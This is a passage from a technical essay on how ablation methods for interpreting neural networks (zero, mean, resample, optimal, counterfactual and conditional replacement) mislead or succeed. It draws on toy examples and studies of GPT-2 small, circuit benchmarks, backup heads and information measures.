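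Bhargav and Gu tested mean ablation on their small transformer, which predicts the next vector in a sequence generated by a simple recurrence. When they replaced the outputs of the middle layer's heads with their means over 1,000 samples, the mean squared error rose from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The typical error so rose from about 0.010 to 0.014, on sequences whose longest vector has a length between 1 and 2. Both mean squared errors are rounded to one digit, so the true increase could be anything from almost nothing to nearly fivefold.

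They conclude that these heads' outputs don't depend much on their inputs. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the model makes little use of whatever variation there is in those outputs. They also give no corresponding figure for zero ablation, so we can't tell how much the choice of ablation matters here.

### All 156 heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small

Comparing the methods across a whole network shows what happens to a typical unit. Li and Janson did this in GPT-2 small, ablating each attention head and MLP block one at a time. The task was again to name the person who received the apple. They measured the loss gap as the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the ablated model's.

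| Replacement | Average loss gap | Δ_opt as a share of the gap (median unit) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

Compared with zero ablation, the average gap is 31% lower with mean ablation, which keeps the offset, 4% lower with resample ablation, and 94% lower with optimal ablation, which fits the constant. If the model were linear and the loss were squared error, the 31% would equal the contribution of the offsets.

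The other linear predictions were that resample ablation would score twice as high as mean ablation, and that optimal ablation would score the same as mean ablation. In GPT-2 small, the average gap under resample ablation is only 1.4 times the mean-ablation gap, and the optimal-ablation gap is about a twelfth of the mean-ablation gap.

The medians differ from the averages. For the median unit, the optimal gap is 33.0% of the mean-ablation gap and 17.7% of the resample gap. This suggests that resampling scores roughly 1.9 times as high as mean ablation, though the estimate is rough because a ratio of two medians isn't the median ratio. The linear prediction of 2 therefore seems quite good for a typical unit. By the same rough method, mean ablation removes about two-thirds of a typical unit's zero-ablation score, far more than the 31% by which it lowers the average. But the prediction for optimal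 ablation still fails, because the optimal gap is only a third of the mean-ablation gap.

Averages and medians differ because a minority of high-scoring units can dominate an average. For half of the units, the optimal gap is at least 33% of the mean-ablation gap. Over all units, the optimal gaps add up to only 8.6% of the mean-ablation gaps, so this half can account for at most about 26% of the mean-ablation total. The other half, whose scores fall by two-thirds or more when the constant is fitted, must account for at least 74%. That half includes the highest-scoring units, which researchers would naturally study first.

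Li and Janson attribute the whole difference between the mean and optimal gaps to spoofing, but some of it may come from the pooled mean they used at late positions. The model predicts the name at the last token, which is always one of those positions, so mean ablation inserts an average over several positions there. The fitted constant is also shared across these positions, but training can adapt it to the last one, so it could do better than the pooled mean even in a linear network.

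This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The mean needs no pooling on their year-completion task, but optimal ablation still gave circuits with by far the lowest loss. However, those experiments ablated many connections at once instead of single units.

### Is counterfactual ablation the right yardstick?

Li and Janson judged how well each method ranks the units by comparing its ranking with that of counterfactual ablation, which takes the unit's output from an altered prompt. They altered each prompt by replacing its names with other random names, all different. A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods put the units in the same order.

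They chose this comparison because the two prompts share most of their tokens, so the replacement value is less likely to conflict with what other units have computed about the input. Of the methods they compared with it, optimal ablation agrees best and zero ablation by far the least. Zero ablation is also the only one of these methods that would change a strictly constant unit, so its poor agreement is what you'd expect if offsets distort the ranking.

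But a method can agree with counterfactual ablation and still be inaccurate, because counterfactual ablation is only partial. The altered prompt contains some information about the original. For example, a unit that identifies the sentence template has the same output on both prompts and scores zero, even though a total ablation would remove that information and the model may need it.

An ablation can look harmless because it leaves information in place. In a factual-recall experiment with GPT-2-XL, a larger version of the same model, Li and Janson added random noise to the words naming a subject, such as "Eiffel Tower". This lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%. Replacing the same words with a constant lowered it to 8.7%, even though they had trained the constant to keep that probability as high as possible. The noise probably did less damage because it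 left the model with some information about the subject.

Counterfactual ablation also does damage by inserting the wrong names. It can't delete more information than a total ablation does, and the optimal gap is an upper bound on the damage from deleting all of a unit's information. Averaged over the 156 units, the optimal gap is 0.0035 and the counterfactual gap is 0.0296, so at least 88% of the counterfactual gap must come from this spoofing. For the median unit, the two gaps are close, so spoofing again seems to be a problem mainly for units with high scores.

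The ranking also depends on the choice of altered prompts, so its correlations might be different with another set. Mueller and colleagues point out that a counterfactual input largely defines the task. If the altered prompt contains a random name, the model only has to make the right name more likely than the random one, which isn't the same as producing the right name.

A correlation of 0.907 shows that, for this task, optimal ablation gives much the same ranking as a carefully designed test but doesn't require matched prompts. It doesn't show that either ranking is correct.

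### Circuits that depend on the replacement

The differences are larger when researchers ablate most of a network. Li and Janson searched for circuits that keep 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections and still predict the right name. The best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss gap 32% lower than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. The gap under resample ablation was therefore about three times as large as the gap under mean ablation.

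The direction of this result was expected, because a fitted constant should do less damage than the mean or a random sample. A comparison with circuits that earlier researchers worked out by hand is more informative. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, an automated search found circuits for the names task that were smaller than the hand-made one and had gaps 84 to 85% lower. On the years task, the gaps were 70 to 84% lower. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size as the hand-made ones had gaps only 29% lower for names and 42% lower for years.

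Li and Janson argue that the hand-made circuits contain the important parts, and that the other methods score them poorly because of spoofing. This is plausible, but the fitted constants could also be making up for something the hand-made circuits lack.

*MIB*, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, gives a less favourable result for optimal ablation. For each method, they built circuits of many sizes and measured what share of the full model's preference for the right answer each circuit recovered. They then averaged this share's distance from 1 over all sizes, so lower is better. They also trained one model to perform the names task with a known circuit, so they could measure how often a connection from the true circuit ranked above one from outside it, where 0.5 is chance.

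| Replacement used in the search | Distance, GPT-2 small, names | Distance, Qwen-2.5, names | Distance, Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Score on the known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Optimal | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| None (random ranking) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Mean and optimal ablation give similar results overall, and counterfactual ablation does better on all three distances. Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual ablation to do better because they also used it to score the finished circuits. On the known circuit, where the score doesn't depend on a choice of ablation, counterfactual ablation does worst of the three methods.

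That reversal suggests the scoring method explains part of counterfactual ablation's advantage, but the difference is small and comes from a single model. Scores on the known circuit can also be erratic. A slower method that measures each connection's effect exactly, also with counterfactual ablation, scored 0.28, worse than the random ranking. Mueller and colleagues suggest that such results could come from using fewer examples for the slower method.

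The benchmark isn't a full test of optimal ablation either. The search in this comparison estimates the effect of the fitted constant by multiplying the change in the unit's output by the model's slope at the original output, instead of running the model with the constant in place. This estimate loses most of what makes a fitted constant useful.

Take the unit that outputs +1 or −1 and feeds a squaring step. The slope is 2A, so for any constant a the average estimated effect is

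E[(a − A)·2A] = 2a·E[A] − 2·E[A²] = −2.

The estimate is the same for the mean, a = 0, and the optimal constant, a = 1, but the actual average effects are −1 and 0. A search that relies on this estimate can't detect that the optimal constant leaves the output intact, so it's no surprise that mean and optimal ablation score alike.

If two ablation methods produce different circuits, the model doesn't necessarily have two mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models of different sizes, all for the task of copying a token from earlier in the prompt, and varied how common the tokens were. The circuits contained different connections, but a circuit found with rare tokens generally worked on common ones too, and vice versa. Even repeated searches with the same kind of tokens gave different circuits that did the same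 job.

Makou and colleagues note that the choice between zero, mean and resampled values can also change which circuit a search finds. Their results suggest checking how much circuits differ between repeated runs of one method, and whether each circuit still works under the other method, before attributing a difference to the ablation method.

The choice of which connections to keep can affect the scores even more than the choice of replacement value. Some researchers keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, while others keep only the connections that the search selected. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

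Zero ablation can also make a circuit look better than it is, as it did in *Through the Looking Glass*, where the zeros also removed components that work against the prediction. Resampling may make a circuit look worse than it is, by pushing the model towards another prompt's answer. But zero ablation doesn't always favour the circuit. In the work on extracting smaller models for single tasks, a submodel needed more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

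## Which errors remain after the constant is preserved?

Some units score highly under every total ablation even though the model's output never changes. Suppose units a and b each output +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, and they always have the same sign. The next step multiplies them, so the output is always 1. Replacing a with a constant c makes the output cb, and because b is +1 as often as −1,

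Δ(c) = E[(cb − 1)²] = c² + 1.

The lowest score any constant can reach is 1, at c = 0, which is also the mean. Resampling gives *a* the wrong sign half the time, which changes the output from 1 to −1, so the score is 2. Averaging the outputs over many resampled runs gives 0, which is still not the true output of 1. By contrast, for the unit that fed a squaring step, the constant +1 left every output intact.

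This can also happen without multiplication. The two units that add s and −s to the output always cancel, but replacing just one of them gives a score of at least 1 with any constant and 2 with resampling.

### Is the score for a wrong?

You could call this an error, because the output is the same on every input and so carries no information about x, or you could call it right, because the model needs a to cancel the sign of b.

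Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, present the same example as a logic gate. One input is a coin toss Z, the other, X, is a copy of Z, and the gate outputs 0 if the two agree and 1 if they differ, so its output is always 0. They argue that the link from X still matters, because without it the gate would not output 0 for both values of Z.

The disagreement is about which claim the score should support. The output depends on a while b keeps its usual value, but a passes no information about the input on to the output. Strictly, a isn't a false positive, since the multiplication does use its sign, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the score that this sign reaches the output.

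Ablating both units together can settle the second claim. Setting both to +1 leaves every output at 1, so the pair scores 0. As with the units that cancel, resampling both from the same x′ gives 0 and separate draws give 2. Janzing and colleagues insist on separate draws because they require that if a set of links has no influence, no link in it has any. Shared draws would break that rule here, since the pair would score 0 and unit a alone would score 2. The rule suits mapping which connections a mechanism needs, but anyone studying what the output reveals about the input has to accept that a pair of units can be dispensable when neither is dispensable alone.

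The practical difficulty is knowing which units to pair. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million groups of three.

### Damage isn't measured in bits

Even when later layers use a unit's information, the loss gap doesn't measure how much information the unit carries. Suppose a unit outputs 9.99 or 10.01 with equal chance, and the next step subtracts 10 and multiplies by 1,000. The unit carries one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, and mean ablation gives a loss gap of 100. A second unit takes 1,024 equally likely values, evenly spaced between −0.01 and 0.01, and adds directly to the output. It carries ten bits, but its loss gap is about 0.00003.

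There is a special case in which a loss gap does equal an amount of information. Average the model's output probabilities over many resampled values of the unit, then take the KL divergence from the full model's output. For a single link, this is the measure of causal strength that Janzing and colleagues propose. They prove that it splits into two terms:

strength = I(A; Y | Z) + D.

Here A is the unit, Y is the output, and Z is everything else the output depends on. I(A; Y | Z) is the information A gives about Y once Z is known. D measures how far the prediction of Y from Z shifts when A no longer varies with Z.

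If A is independent of Z, D is zero and the score is purely an amount of information. In the earlier two-input classifier, where the output depended on only one unit, the loss of log 2 is exactly one bit. In the logic gate, Z already determines X, so the first term is zero and the whole score of one bit comes from D. Units in a trained network tend to vary together, so D may be a large part of their scores.

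### Information that passes through a node

Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, compared information with damage in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network has 20 hidden nodes between the image and the ten outputs. They trained one network on all ten digits. They built another by combining ten smaller networks, each with two hidden nodes and trained to recognise a single digit, so they knew in advance which nodes served which digit.

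Their measure, relay information, is the information that the correct digit, the network's answer and the values of a set of hidden nodes all share, given the values of the remaining hidden nodes. Conditioning on the remaining nodes excludes a node that only copies one the network uses to produce its answer. To estimate relay information, they reduced each node's value to 0 or 1.

They then knocked out sets of nodes by forcing their values to 0. In a regression that also included set size, relay information explained at least 75% of the variance in the knockout effect in the composite network and at least 45% in the full network. They attribute the full network's weaker result to its spreading information over many nodes.

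Some of the unexplained damage may come from the knockout itself, which is zero ablation. Hintze and Adami recognise that any fixed value can mislead when a node is constant, and they chose 0 as the closest thing to removing the node. But setting a constant node to 0 removes its offset, which can cause damage even though the node's relay information is zero. Repeating the regression with mean ablation would show how much of the unexplained damage comes from offsets.

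The output of node *a* never varies, so it shares no information with anything and its relay information is 0. No total ablation can give it that score. Relay information is also 0 for a node with an exact duplicate, because the node adds no information that the duplicate lacks. In the composite network, one node appeared to relay information about the digit 1 but was entirely redundant.

A network can also store information across several nodes so that removing any one of them loses all of it. Hintze and Adami call such information encrypted, and *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* (Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2021) develops a way to measure this property. Suppose u is a random sign that depends on an irrelevant detail of the input, v = us, and the model outputs uv, which equals s. Seeing only u or only v reveals nothing about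 s. Yet replacing u with any constant gives a score of at least 1, and this time the score is clearly right.

### Two rankings of the same neurons

Newer work on language models finds that the units carrying the most information often differ from those that do the most damage when ablated. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) gave five models a record containing a website's domain name and IP address, and asked for one of the two. Within the heads that mattered most, they ranked each number in a head's output by how much zeroing it lowered the log-probability of the right answer, and separately by how much its value revealed about whether the prompt was one of these questions or plain arithmetic.

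The two rankings had the same number at the top in only one of the five models. In three others, the top numbers were different but came from the same head, and in the last they came from different heads. In Qwen3-8B, a classifier using the number with the highest ablation score scored 0.665, little better than the average of 0.633 for classifiers using a random number from the same head (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A classifier using the whole head scored 1.000.

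Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of questions. The kind of prompt doesn't determine which address the model should copy. A unit that encodes only the kind of prompt has the same value on all the network questions, like the Python unit on Python prompts, so zeroing it removes an offset. The one case of agreement could be such a unit, and mean ablation over the network questions would help test this.

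*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) reports better agreement between a ranking of heads and the effects of intervening on them. The researchers measured how the size of each head's output varied as a model wrote 100 tokens, and ranked heads by synergy (information available only from two heads together) minus redundancy (information available from either). Ablating the most synergistic heads first changed the models' behaviour more than ablating heads in random order, and adding noise to the most redundant heads did the least harm to maths scores. But the synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the random heads came from the whole model, so some of the difference between the two ablation orders may be due to which layers were ablated.

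The opposite mismatch, in which an observer can decode information that later layers don't use, is also well documented. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines tiny transformers that process nested brackets. A classifier can read the nesting depth from their internal values, but ablating the directions it reads has almost no effect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a similar result in image models that count objects. In the final layers, the count is easy to decode from individual image patches, but replacing those patches' values barely changes the answer.

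### Spare copies and counterweights

A low ablation score is harder to interpret when another unit can supply the same information. Suppose a and b both carry the signal s = ±1, and the next step outputs the sign of a + b. Fixing a at 0 leaves the sum equal to s, so a scores 0, and so does b. Fixing both at 0 loses the signal and scores 1. (Resampling a alone does detect it, with a score of 0.5, because the wrong sign cancels b.)

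Something similar happens in GPT-2 small on the task of naming who received the apple. Three heads, the "name movers", play a large part in writing the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight known backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads together with their backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

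Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model may fail to find such backups, because a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant unit in output, slope and ablation score. Their method therefore scores each head twice, once with the primary heads present and once with them removed, and ranks heads by how much their score increases. In the sign example, b's score would rise from 0 to 1 once a is removed.

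On the names task, this ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other groups of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to 40%, so the result depends on removing the primary heads. The method's main limitation is therefore that a researcher has to know the primary heads already.

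Missing offsets can't fully explain low scores of this kind, because they also occur under mean ablation. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) mean-ablates the five heads in each model that most strongly attend to what followed an earlier copy of the current token. This removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the models' gain from repeated text, including 4.7% in GPT-2-medium and 3.6% in GPT-2-large, two of the larger models. In Pythia-2.8B, mean-ablating 443 of the 1,024 heads removed 97.1% of the gain, compared with 2.9% for a control group of the same size. Other heads may start doing the same work when the five are ablated, or they may have been doing it all along.

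Damage scores measured separately can also add up to more than the damage from ablating the same heads together. In four of the models, the damage from the five heads plus the damage from the rest of their group was well over the damage from ablating the whole group. You'd expect this if the heads work in sequence, since disabling either of two steps in a sequence stops the whole computation.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent compensation is usually something the intact model was already doing. They varied the true-or-false signal in one or two important neurons and measured how much each later unit contributed to the model's verdict. If λ is the signal's position on their scale from +1 (normal) to −1 (opposite), the contribution follows a straight line:

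contribution = own + γλ.

Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These 52 "counterweights" oppose the signal in normal operation, so when the signal weakens, their opposition weakens too. If a neuron adds 10 to the right answer's lead and a counterweight subtracts 3 in response, removing the neuron's signal lowers the lead by 7, even though no backup has switched on. That drop correctly measures what the model loses but understates the 10 that the neuron writes.

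On the names task, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. This fits poorly with the idea of dormant backups. But Ahmad and colleagues claim the law only for signals between the normal value and its opposite, and removing three whole heads could be a more drastic change than that.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes, one by one, ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from the text. As more heads are removed, the backup heads respond more strongly, while the heads that normally suppress copied tokens weaken until they suppress almost nothing.

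A small effect can also mean that the performance measure is insensitive. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) tests Geneformer, a model of gene activity. Some of its heads reflect known links between genes better than others, but zeroing the heads that did this best didn't affect the model's predictions about disrupted genes. The paper interprets this as evidence that the information is spread across the whole network. But the prediction score also stayed at 0.704 when the MLP outputs in layers 13 to 15 were zeroed, so it may not depend on that part of the network at all.

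### Zeroing the wrong 64 numbers

Some errors come from the code. Each head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers. The model joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads into a list of 768 and multiplies it by an output matrix. Ablating one head requires replacing its 64 numbers before this multiplication, because afterwards any block of 64 contains contributions from all 12 heads.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) compares the correct method with an existing program that zeroed the block after the multiplication. GPT-2 small saw four words followed by the first three again, and had to predict the fourth. The two methods' scores for all 144 heads had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads didn't overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001. Replacing zero with the mean or a fitted constant wouldn't fix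 this error, because the program would still put the new value in the wrong place.

Huang also asks for a measure that can change when an ablation does damage. GPT-2 small got 0% of a set of addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task it got 99.5% right, so an ablation could make it much less confident without changing any answers. The log-probability of the right answer can register damage in both cases.

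The third requirement is matched controls. Huang chose the five heads that scored highest on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Zeroing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random groups of either kind lowered it as much.

These controls show that the effect is large and repeatable, but they can't show that it comes from lost information. The always-10 unit would pass them too, because removing its offset does the same damage on every set of examples. Comparing the damage across tasks is more informative. Removing the five heads damaged copying more than addition, but the difference wasn't clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker still in a larger repeat (p = 0.274). The damage could therefore come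 from removing large offsets or from removing heads that every task needs. Huang acknowledges that mean ablation or resampling would be a natural check but did not run either.

### Drawing a value that fits the other units

The score for a is high because the replacement conflicts with b. One proposed remedy is conditional sampling, which draws the replacement from the values the unit takes when the other units have their current values. Researchers already use this method to test the importance of a model's inputs. In the multiplication example, a is +1 whenever b is +1, so the draw always returns a's current value and the score is 0.

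Conditional sampling also returns 0 when a matters. Suppose b always equals a, and the model outputs a and ignores b. The output depends entirely on a, but conditional sampling never changes a.

An example from Janzing and colleagues helps explain why. Suppose older people are more likely to get a vaccine but benefit less from it. To measure its effect, they imagine handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age, which corresponds to ordinary resampling. Conditional sampling would reassign doses only among people of the same age. If everyone over 60 has had the vaccine and nobody younger has, this changes nobody's vaccination status, so the measured effect is zero however well the vaccine works.

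In the linear case with squared loss, conditional sampling multiplies the resample score of a single-number unit by 1 − R², where R² is the share of the unit's variance that the other units predict. If they predict 99% of it, the score falls by a factor of 100. Li and Janson expect the rest of a layer to predict each neuron very well, in which case nearly every neuron would score close to zero.

Conditioning the replacement on fewer units would leave more variation to test. For images, some researchers draw a pixel's replacement conditioned only on a small surrounding patch. But a network has no obvious equivalent of a patch, and the score would depend on which units the researcher chose. The replacement also carries information about the current input through those units, so this isn't a total ablation.

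### Training the network to expect missing units

Dropout changes the network instead of the replacement value, so that later layers treat a zero as a missing unit. In the multiplication example, a zero from either unit would make the output 0 instead of 1, so training would push the network to produce the 1 another way.

Retraining with dropout produces a different network, and Li and Janson object that this doesn't help someone who wants to understand an existing model. They also point out that dropout rewards the network for doing well while units are missing, which lowers every unit's zero-ablation score. The easiest way for the network to do well under dropout is to spread the same computation over many units. Each unit's score might then accurately measure what the network loses without it, but the scores would be of little use for finding where the computation happens. Dropout would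 remove some false positives by making spare copies of a computation more common.

Training also has to drop the same units that the researcher later ablates. If it drops each of a head's 64 numbers independently with probability 10%, all 64 are zero together with probability 10⁻⁶⁴, so later layers never learn to handle a missing head.
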